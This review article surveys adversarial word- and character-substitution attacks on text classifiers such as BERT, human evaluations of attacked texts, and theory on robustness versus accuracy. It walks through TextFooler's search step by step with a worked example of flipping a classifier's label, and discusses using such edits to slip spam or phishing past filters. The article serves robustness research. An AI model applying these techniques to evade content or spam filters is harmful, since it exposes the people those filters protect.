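# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers: what defences assume, what they cost in accuracy, and whether a different architecture avoids the cost

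## How text classifiers are attacked and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, or a positive or a negative review. An adversarial attack edits a text so that the model assigns the wrong label, although for a human reader the right label has not changed, and the edited text is called an adversarial example. Such attacks predate today's language models. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one machine-learning spam filter to find words that could be added to a spam message to get it past another. Ten years later, Christian Szegedy and others reported that image-recognition networks had a similar weakness, since a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice could change the label.

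Text is harder to attack than images in one respect. An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, in whichever direction does most harm, but an edit to text replaces one symbol with another. The reader can see the change, and a single badly chosen word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attacks on text are therefore mostly searches through a list of permitted edits, and much of the argument about defences is over who decides what the list contains. Researchers have proposed many defences, but critics object that these either assume knowledge of the attack or make the classifier worse at its ordinary task.

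### From text to label

A neural classifier looks up each word in a dictionary of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents one word, and words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. The dictionary usually has one extra entry, "unknown", for all the words it lacks (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*). The network uses the vectors to compute a probability for each label. The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest one. An attacker cares about the probabilities as much as the answer, because a fall in that label's probability from 0.96 to 0.80 shows that an edit helped even though the answer has not changed.

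Attack papers most often target BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018. They first trained it on a large body of unlabelled text to predict hidden words from the words around them. Developers turn it into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. Much of the published evidence on attacks and defences concerns the common version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The AG News dataset also recurs throughout the literature. It has 120,000 training texts and 7,600 test texts, averaging 43 words, and each belongs to one of four topics (world, sports, business, or science and technology).

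### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

Character edits alter spelling. Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts single letters, for example changing "Artist" to "Artsit". People can read the typo without much trouble, but a model with a fixed dictionary has no entry for it and uses the "unknown" vector, which may be very different from the vector for the original word. Word edits replace whole words, usually with synonyms. Sentence edits reword a phrase or the whole sentence, most often by paraphrase. *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (Vijayaraghavan, 2019) combines paraphrases with character edits in a single attack.

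*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) points out that a spelling checker in front of the classifier easily removes character edits. Replacing a word with a synonym passes any spelling checker. According to *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), word edits have attracted the most research because they succeed more often and produce better texts. Tests of defences also tend to use word edits.

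A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change and what queries they may send to the classifier. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model itself, including its parameters, and can calculate directly how strongly each word affects the output. In the score-based setting, the attacker can only submit texts, but receives the class probabilities. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a real example, a commercial sentiment service that returned a confidence value for "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with every request. In the label-only setting, the service returns only the winning label, so the attacker sees no sign of progress until the label changes. Deleting words one at a time, the simplest way to find the important ones, stops working because a single deletion rarely changes the label.

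Papers often call an attack "black-box" whenever the attacker lacks the model's parameters, whether the attacker sees confidence scores or only predictions. For example, TextBugger's threat model allows that a service may return only a prediction, but its black-box algorithm needs the scores because it ranks sentences and words by confidence values. A threat model should also cover how many requests the attacker can make. Li and colleagues note that online services limit free use, and an attack that needs thousands of requests per text may be impractical against them.

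### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a score-based word attack that has since become a standard test. It searches for an edited version of a text that the classifier labels differently but whose measured similarity to the original stays above a threshold. The search has four parts.

First it ranks the words. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If $F_Y(X)$ is the probability that the model gives label $Y$ for text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, the importance of that word is

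$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}).$$

If deleting a word changes the label, the formula adds the rise in the new label's probability. The attack then excludes function words such as "the" and "when" from replacement, because replacing them makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Next, starting with the most important word, TextFooler lists up to 50 synonyms. These are the words whose vectors are closest to that word's vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (identical directions score 1). Ordinary word vectors would work badly here. Li and colleagues observed when they built TextBugger that some word vectors place "better" near "worst", because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence. TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted specifically for finding synonyms.

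Two filters then shorten the list. The first keeps only candidates that are the same part of speech as the original word. The second keeps a candidate only if the sentence containing it scores above a threshold for similarity to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Human readers have to judge how well this second filter preserves the meaning.

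Finally, TextFooler replaces words greedily, making the best available swap at each word in the ranking without going back. If any candidates change the label, it uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word.

For example, a classifier correctly labels the one-line film review "The story is gripping and the cast superb" as positive. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

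| Text submitted to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.96 |
| "superb" deleted | 0.70 |
| "gripping" deleted | 0.79 |
| "cast" deleted | 0.93 |
| "story" deleted | 0.95 |
| "superb" replaced by "excellent" | 0.95 |
| "superb" replaced by "magnificent" | 0.88 |
| "superb" replaced by "wondrous" | 0.71 |
| "wondrous" kept, "gripping" replaced by "riveting" | 0.66 |
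| "wondrous" kept, "gripping" replaced by "absorbing" | 0.45 |
| "wondrous" kept, "gripping" replaced by "seizing" | 0.31 |

Deleting "superb" lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.26, and deleting "gripping" lowers it by 0.17, so the attack starts with "superb". It discards candidates such as "splendidly", an adverb, without testing them on the classifier. None of the three remaining replacements for "superb" changes the label, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which lowers the probability most. For "gripping", both "absorbing" and "seizing" push the probability below one half. The attack chooses "absorbing" because it leaves the sentence closer to the original, although "seizing" lowers the probability further. The resulting sentence, "The story is absorbing and the cast wondrous", is slightly odd English but still plainly praise, and the classifier now labels it negative.

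Greedy search makes the attack practical. Yoo and Qi (2021) calculate in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a full search would cover $(M+1)^N - 1$ edited versions of a text with $N$ words and $M$ possible substitutes for each. For a 43-word news item with 50 substitutes per word, that is more than $10^{73}$ versions. TextFooler needed 357 queries on average to attack a fine-tuned BERT on AG News, and cut its accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% while changing 22% of the words. Longer texts needed proportionally fewer changes. On film reviews averaging 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed.

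Most of this damage comes from choosing the right words to replace. When Jin and colleagues reran the AG News attack with the same share of words changed but picked the words at random, BERT kept 80.8% accuracy. So BERT handles randomly placed synonyms reasonably well but fails when an attacker replaces the few words on which its prediction depends. The similarity filter matters less. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack on short film reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%.

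### Other standard attacks, and attacks at second hand

Four other attacks come up repeatedly, and all of them find the important words and then change them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and takes its replacements from BERT's predictions of what would fit the sentence. It reduced accuracy on AG News to 10.6% with fewer changed words and fewer queries than TextFooler. PWWS (Ren and colleagues) takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and can also swap the name of a person or place for another of the same type. It orders its replacements by combining each word's importance with the damage its best substitute does. TextBugger tries four character edits and one word swap on each important word and keeps whichever lowers the correct label's probability most. DeepWordBug uses only character edits, and picks its targets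 with scoring functions that include how much the output changes when the model processes one more word of the text.

The choice of search method still matters, and newer attacks continue to find errors that older ones miss. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited texts, recombines the most promising and discards the rest. It needs only the classifier's output scores. In its best case, it cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an earlier attack that also draws replacements from BERT, cut it to 27.6%. The genetic algorithm changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, so part of its advantage comes from a looser limit on edits.

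All these methods normally query the model under attack. An attacker who cannot do that may craft adversarial examples against a different model, but only some of these transfer, meaning that they also fool the target. Jin and colleagues took film reviews that TextFooler had edited until a recurrent network (an older design that processes a text word by word) misclassified them, and gave them to BERT, which classified 87.9% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked BERT directly on the same dataset, BERT's accuracy was 13.6%. Transfer was stronger on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where BERT classified 59.3% to 67.7% of the transferred examples correctly.

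A robustness figure is more informative when the attack targets the defended model itself. If a researcher generates adversarial examples once, against an undefended model, and then tests a defended model on that fixed set, the result measures resistance to transferred examples. Even a different model with no defence can do well on such a test. In a fair test, the attack can query the defended model, including its defence, and search for that model's own weak points.

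### Three scores

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test texts correctly. An attack then edits those 940 texts to try to cause errors, and succeeds with 735, leaving 205 correctly classified. Clean accuracy is the share of unedited texts classified correctly (940 out of 1,000, or 94.0%). Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts still classified correctly after the attack (205 out of 1,000, or 20.5%). The attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack turned into errors (735 out of 940, or 78.2%). Any two of these scores determine the third, since accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

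Published success rates do not always match the rates calculated from published accuracies. In *ROIC-DM*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report that BERT's accuracy on AG News falls from 94.0% on clean text to 20.5% under attack by TextFooler. Those figures imply a success rate of 78.2%, but the reported rate is 78.9%. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but, because attacks are slow, ran the attacks on only 500 randomly chosen texts. A success rate of 78.9% would require a clean accuracy of about 97% on that smaller sample. Differences of about a point between published success rates therefore mean little.

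The choice of denominator can cause larger discrepancies. Yoo and Qi divide successful attacks by "total attacks", and Yuan and colleagues by the number of "involved texts", but neither phrase makes clear how to treat the 60 texts that were misclassified before the attack. Including them in the denominator lowers the success rate in the example to 73.5%, while also counting them as successes raises it to 79.5%. Jin and colleagues' definition is no clearer, but their numbers fit the 735-out-of-940 convention. On the sentence-pair task, one model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, which gives the 95.8% success rate they report.

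No single score is enough to judge robustness. A defence could lower the number of texts classified correctly before the attack from 940 to 840 and leave the number correct afterwards at 205. The attack success rate would fall from 78.2% to 75.6%, which looks like an improvement, but the classifier would get no more texts right under attack and 100 fewer right without one. In a more extreme case, a classifier that always answers "sports" has an attack success rate of zero, because no edit can change its answer. The AG News test set has equal numbers of texts in its four classes, so this classifier scores 25% both on clean text and under attack, and its accuracy under attack is higher than that of the fine-tuned BERT in the worked example. A claim about robustness therefore needs to include clean accuracy.

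Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack and its settings, not just the model. Three papers report it for BERT on AG News under TextFooler. Jin and colleagues found 12.5%, Yuan and colleagues 20.5%, and Lu and colleagues 70.1%. The three classifiers had nearly the same accuracy on clean text, at 94.2%, 94.0% and 94.7%. Lu and colleagues' figure is probably higher mainly because they made every attack use one shared synonym set, a fixed list of the replacements allowed for each word, to compare defences on equal terms. The papers differ in other details too. A defence that reaches 70% may therefore have improved robustness greatly or not at all, depending on the undefended model's accuracy under the same attack and settings.

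A text that survives an attack may still be vulnerable. TextFooler tries only a few hundred of an enormous number of permitted edits, so it can miss one that would succeed. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy that would remain against a perfect search over the same edits. A better attack can lower that bound, but only a mathematical proof covering every permitted edit can establish a lower bound.

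### Defence patches and the two claims against them

Most defences leave the existing classifier in place and add something to it. Yuan and colleagues sort them into three families. Adversarial training continues the classifier's training on altered examples, which are either edited texts or ordinary texts with their word vectors shifted in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Detection adds a filter that tries to identify attacked texts before the classifier's answer is used. Purification rewrites or partly regenerates every incoming text, for instance by masking some words and having a language model fill the gaps, in the hope of removing the attacker's chosen words.

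Yuan and colleagues argue that patches either need knowledge a defender will not realistically have or give up too much accuracy. This is the first of the two claims at issue. They say training and detection need adversarial examples in advance, but none exist before an attack, and attacked texts are hard to pick out afterwards. Their objection about accuracy applies to purification, which needs no such knowledge but has to process every text, attacked or not, and so damages some that were fine.

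The complaint that a defence needs "knowledge of the attack" is more plausible on some readings than on others. The defence might need samples of the attacker's actual texts, which would be a serious obstacle for anyone protecting a live system. It might need the attacker's synonym set, or something close to it. Or it might assume only that attackers replace words with similar words, which is a very weak assumption because the standard attacks do this. A developer can also produce training examples by running a public attack on their own model, without waiting for a real attack. Experiments can show whether robustness gained that way carries over to a different attack.

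The second claim is that a different architecture can be robust without a patch and without losing clean accuracy. Yuan and colleagues argue this for a classifier they built from a diffusion model, a type of model trained to remove noise step by step. This claim is separate from the first, since patches could be as bad as the critics say without the new architecture being any better, and the architecture could work well even if some patches do too. The second claim is also harder to establish, because the standard attacks were developed against conventional classifiers and rely on steady, informative probabilities to guide their search. When one of these attacks fails against a new kind of model, the model may be robust, or the search may not suit it.

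## Studies with human readers: whether attacked texts keep their meaning

An attack success rate counts every changed answer as the classifier's mistake. This is correct only if the original label still applies to the edited text, and standard attacks check that with automatic similarity scores, not human readers. If those scores let through edits that turn praise into criticism, published success rates are too high and classifiers are less fragile than they appear.

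The papers that introduced the attacks reported that people still understood the texts. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced a genetic attack, reported that people classified its examples correctly and found them similar to the originals. These checks were small. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) counted two human judges for TextFooler, three for BERT-ATTACK, six for PWWS and 20 for the genetic attack.

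*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of good and bad substitutions. In one review, an attack changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which reversed the label from a fine-tuned BERT. Both versions clearly advise against watching, so the classifier made the error. Another review praised the film's makers for delivering "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. The attack counts as a success, although many readers would also judge the new text negative.

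### What readers answered

Morris and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to compare original and attacked reviews side by side. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The study used 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten ratings for each example. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, where 4 meant "agree". The wording of the question matters because, as Morris and colleagues warn, people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

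Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked about single substitutions. Workers saw each replaced word in a short fragment of the text and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the change kept the fragment's meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions averaged above 5, "somewhat agree". To get from words to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues required every substitution in a text to pass and treated the substitutions as independent. If one substitution passes with probability $p$, and an attack changes $i$ words with probability $P(i)$, then

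$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i P(i)\,p^i.$$

If each substitution independently preserves meaning with probability $p = 0.24$, a text with one substitution keeps its meaning 24% of the time, a text with two 5.8%, and a text with three 1.4%. This calculation is the basis for the study's conclusion that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. However, nobody rated the whole texts, and the calculation disqualifies a text for a single imprecise synonym. A review can also lose some of its meaning and still deserve the same label, as when "riveting" becomes "entertaining".

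Dyrmishi and colleagues tested directly whether readers still give attacked texts the dataset's label. They showed 378 adults texts of up to 50 words from nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. In the main part of the questionnaire, each participant read five attacked and five unedited reviews, one at a time in mixed order. They marked each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Participants gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of the unedited reviews and 71.9% of the attacked ones. The table compares their answers for four of the attacks with the ratings Hauser and colleagues collected.

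| Texts | Readers gave the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Readers suspected a computer (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Single substitutions that kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 7% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 3% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but reach very different conclusions about TextFooler. Nearly all its texts fail the meaning test, but on the label test the difference from unedited reviews was not statistically significant. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the number of changed words had no effect on whether readers gave the right label, whereas under the formula above, validity falls sharply as more words change. The 96–99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many labels changed.

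Text that sounds natural does not always keep its meaning. Of the four attacks, BAE produced the texts that aroused the least suspicion, but readers did little better than guessing at their sentiment. BAE picks words that a language model rates as likely in the sentence, so it can replace "wonderful" with "terrible", which fits almost anywhere that "wonderful" does. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combined human judgements with automatic measures, likewise found that most attacks fool the classifier but often produce unnatural language and fail to preserve the label properly.

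A worse figure has been reported for a newer white-box attack, presented in *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which also pushes its texts towards fluency. It succeeded on 93.5% of attempts against BERT on a sentiment dataset, and its texts were the most fluent of six attacks by an automatic measure. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) cites Hou and colleagues as reporting that 56.5% of their attacks changed the meaning. In Hou and colleagues' human evaluation, annotators labelled each sentence positive or negative, and an example was valid if the answer matched the original label. If the 56.5% comes from that test, it counts changed labels, which are far more damaging to an attack than lost nuance.

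### Why automatic filters miss bad substitutions

Synonym lists go wrong partly because words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and WordNet gives "commend" as a synonym for that sense. It lists "urge" under a different sense, to push for something. PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses, so it permits "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News articles. About 20% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word and 75% belonged to another sense. A program, not a reader, decided which sense each word had, so the figures measure agreement with a dictionary. This test can be stricter than a reader would be. For example, Chiang and Lee regard most changes of word form as ungrammatical, and "film" to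 "films" is a change of word form.

Their tests of the filters are more informative. They replaced words in news articles with either antonyms or synonyms, and the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to measure sentence similarity, scored both versions about equally close to the original. TextFooler's word vectors do separate antonyms well, but they do little to distinguish synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence from those that don't. Grammar checking also misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, LanguageTool, a widely used open-source checker, reported an average of 0.97 errors.

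Hauser and colleagues found another flaw in TextFooler. Its sentence filter compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When they changed the filter to compare every version with the original and kept the same thresholds, TextFooler's success rate on AG News fell from 85% to 25%. This helps explain why Jin and colleagues saw so little change when they removed the filter.

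### What stricter filters do to attack success

Morris and colleagues chose stricter thresholds based on human ratings. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. (Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7, but both re-evaluations list 0.5 as TextFooler's setting.) They also required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and rejected edits in which LanguageTool found a new error. With these filters, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4 on all three review datasets.

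| Dataset | TextFooler's success rate against BERT | Success rate with strict filters |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |

The word filter reduced the attack's success rate the most. Without it, success on short film reviews went back up to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence filter and 11.6% without the grammar check. The genetic attack's stronger search method could not make up the loss. Under the same strict filters, it reached 12.0% and needed about 160 times as many queries.

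These low rates probably understate BERT's weakness, because strict filters also block good edits. In one of ten randomly chosen attacks that Morris and colleagues print, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The substitution is reasonable, but the strict version of the attack could not fool BERT on that review. Hauser and colleagues likewise object that thresholds set where people agree on average discard many substitutions that people accepted at lower similarity. With more moderate thresholds of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, their corrected TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of AG News texts and 42.6% of Yelp reviews.

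### Correcting the scores

Scores can also be corrected after an attack, if human readers have estimated how often it changes the true label. Let $S$ be the reported success rate and $q$ the share of successes in which the edit changed the true label. An attack normally stops at the first edit that changes the classifier's answer, so when that edit is invalid, nobody knows whether a valid one would have worked too. Counting all such cases as failed attacks gives a corrected success rate of $S(1-q)$. Leaving those texts out of the calculation gives

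$$\frac{S(1-q)}{1-Sq}.$$

The next table applies three values of $q$ to the earlier example of 1,000 texts, in which the attack succeeded on 735 of 940. Each value is the share of attacked texts that readers mislabelled in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study: 14.1% for TextFooler, 28.1% for all nine attacks together and 44.6% for BAE.

| Share of successes that changed the true label | Valid successes | Success rate, invalid cases as failures | Success rate, invalid cases left out | Accuracy under attack, invalid cases as failures |
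|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 735 | 78.2% | 78.2% | 20.5% |
| 14.1% | 631 | 67.1% | 75.5% | 30.9% |
| 28.1% | 528 | 56.2% | 72.0% | 41.2% |
| 44.6% | 407 | 43.3% | 66.5% | 53.3% |

The calculation is only illustrative. The readers judged sentiment, which often depends on a few adjectives, whereas many of the words in a news article usually indicate its topic. Dyrmishi and colleagues also attacked a smaller model than BERT and sampled texts evenly across different amounts of editing.

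The shares are also too high, because readers disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of unedited reviews. The disagreement rate for TextFooler's texts is only about three percentage points higher. If only this excess counts as changed labels, TextFooler's success rate in the example falls from 78.2% to about 76%. On this evidence, BERT does misclassify many texts that people read correctly. BAE's excess is 33 points, so results against BAE need much more caution.

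Invalid examples distort comparisons between defences even more than a single score. In the 28.1% row, 207 edits changed both the correct label and the undefended classifier's answer. With only two labels, such as positive and negative, the new answer is correct, but the standard score counts it as an error. Suppose a defence makes the classifier keep its original answer only in those 207 cases. Its measured accuracy under attack rises from 20.5% to 41.2%, although it now gives 207 more wrong answers. Adversarial training can cause the same fault if the training set labels a "baffling" film "positive", because the model then learns to ignore words that ought to matter.

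### Whether edits have to be invisible

People who receive spam never see an original version to compare it with. The spammer needs them to understand the offer and respond, but may not care whether the wording is odd. Morris and colleagues give an even clearer example, the illegal distribution of PDFs. People who download such a file may know that someone has altered it, and do not mind as long as the content is intact. Yangyi Chen and others ask in the title of a 2022 paper why adversarial perturbations should be imperceptible at all.

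Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, phishing and fake news must get past a filter and then convince a person. They cite a fake news story that escaped a detector after an attack inserted invented names such as "Donald Hobo", and few readers would believe the result. Their participants suspected 60.3% of attacked texts. But the questionnaire had asked them to look for computer-altered text, which people skimming an inbox have not been asked to do.

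How natural a text must look therefore depends on the attacker's purpose. A phishing message has to pass for a real one from a bank, while an insult can be clumsy and still hurt. Both must keep their true label, because evading the filter gains the attacker nothing if the message no longer deceives or insults anyone. For these attackers, the label test is more relevant than Hauser and colleagues' stricter test of meaning.

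The same disagreement affects which edits researchers study. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character edits, partly because people notice them easily. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who were training the text half of a model that matches images with captions, chose character edits because word edits so often change the meaning. Changing a single letter can also turn one word into another, so during training they ruled out edits that produce a different English word. An attacker who doesn't mind clumsy text can use typos as well as awkward synonyms, and so has many more options than Morris and colleagues' strict filters allow.

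## Mathematical results: when robustness must cost accuracy and what can be guaranteed

A robust classifier must give the same answer to a text and to every edited version an attacker could produce. If that requirement alone forces errors on ordinary text, every defence must lower clean accuracy, whatever the architecture. Two well-known results reach opposite conclusions on whether it does because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

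### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features. The first feature matches the label with probability $p$. The others are weak, because each is a random number whose average leans only slightly towards the label:

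$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}, \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of this average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the accuracy of a classifier that relies on it falls to 0.13%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a classifier that uses only the sign of that feature is still right 95% of the time.

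Every way of combining the features has this problem. Among 10,000 unattacked examples, the reliable feature and the average disagree in about 500, and the average is nearly always right. After the attack they disagree in about 9,500, and the reliable feature is right. A classifier cannot distinguish the two kinds of disagreement, so it has to treat them the same way. If it follows the average in a share $q$ of disagreements, its accuracy is about $0.95 + 0.05q$ on unattacked examples and about $0.95(1-q)$ under attack.

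| Share of disagreements in which the classifier follows the weak features | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 76% |
| 80% | 99% | 19% |
| 100% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error is at most $\delta$ and the attacker can shift each feature by $2\eta$ or more, the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. When $p = 0.95$, each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers this limit by 19 points. More training data would not raise the limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

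The proof assumes that a shifted example keeps its original label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shift does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's own definition. Its illustration has a single weak feature, with $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 3$. Suppose an example with label $+1$ has a reliable feature of $-1$ and a weak feature of 3, and the attacker changes the 3 to $-3$. Both features now indicate $-1$. In this distribution, the odds that such an example belongs to class $-1$ are about 590 million to one, so a classifier that answers $-1$ is hardly making a mistake.

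The equivalent in text is a review in which "riveting" has become "baffling" and the rest of the praise has also become criticism. The theorem applies to text only if the attacker can reverse the weak evidence without changing the correct label. Some evidence can probably be reversed this way. If reviewers who write "film" are slightly kinder than those who write "movie", a classifier gains a little accuracy by using the difference, and an attacker can swap the words without changing the review's meaning. We would need experiments to find out how much of BERT's clean accuracy comes from such patterns, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

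### When an accurate and robust classifier exists

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a distribution $r$-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart. For such data, they define a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an example by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class, and more than $r$ from every other class because the original was at least $2r$ away. The classifier therefore still labels it correctly, so its accuracy is 100% with or without the attack.

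Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart images with different labels are in four datasets. In standard experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an attack may change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest test and training images with different labels differed by 0.220 in at least one pixel. In the other datasets, images with different labels were also far enough apart for the size of attack, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images. The classes in the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used are not far enough apart, because normal distributions have no outer limit and the two classes overlap.

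Real networks still lose accuracy when developers train them to be robust. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of clean test images correctly and none under attack, while an adversarially trained network classified 83.5% correctly when clean and 43.5% under attack. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked *training* images correctly, so its robustness failed to generalise to new images. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one robust network's accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% when clean and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% on clean images, so the robust network was still less accurate on them.

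A robust classifier can exist without anyone being able to train it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which one coordinate always gives the label, so a learner can easily find a simple rule with perfect clean accuracy. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but the pattern it needs can be any yes-or-no function on the corners of a $(d-1)$-dimensional hypercube. With $d = 31$ there are more than a billion corners, and knowing the labels at some corners does not help predict the labels at others.

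### Whether texts are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues' proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of changed words, but they measured distances only between images. If an attacker may replace a word with any other word, reviews with opposite labels can be too close together. "The story is gripping" and "The story is dull" differ by one word, so no classifier can label both correctly and also keep its label the same after every one-word change.

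With a list of permitted synonyms, the condition is that no text can be reached by permitted edits from two texts with different labels. A perfect robust classifier then exists in principle, because it can give each reachable text the label shared by the texts that lead to it. A careful synonym list might come close to meeting this condition, but the lists that attacks use often don't. For example, a classifier that resists BAE's change from "wonderful" to "terrible" must give "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible" the same label, so it gets one of them wrong even without an attack.

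Labels also cause overlap. Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study disagreed with some of the dataset's labels even on unedited reviews, so reviews with nearly the same content may have different labels. Neither theorem therefore settles whether robustness must reduce accuracy for text. That depends on which edits the defender wants to resist, and a looser synonym list makes the loss harder to avoid.

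### Ignoring harmless edits while noticing important ones

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when an edit changes the correct label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls such examples "obstinate", and calls examples "fickle" when an edit changes the model's answer but not the correct label. Standard attacks look only for fickle examples. A classifier that always answers "sports" has no fickle examples, but every edit that changes a text's topic from sports to something else produces an obstinate one.

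Chen and colleagues tested whether training against one failure worsens the other. They used MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. One attack replaced words with synonyms, while the other replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same. They compared ordinary training with A2T, Yoo and Qi's adversarial training method, and with SAFER, which trains on texts in which words have been randomly replaced with synonyms from a list.

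| Training of BERT on MNLI | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced adversarial training (triplet version) | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks by more than two thirds but made the model miss more antonyms. With RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the success rate of antonym attacks rose further, from 55.9% to 67.2%. This side effect barely shows in the clean score, because ordinary test sets contain few pairs of texts that differ by one decisive word.

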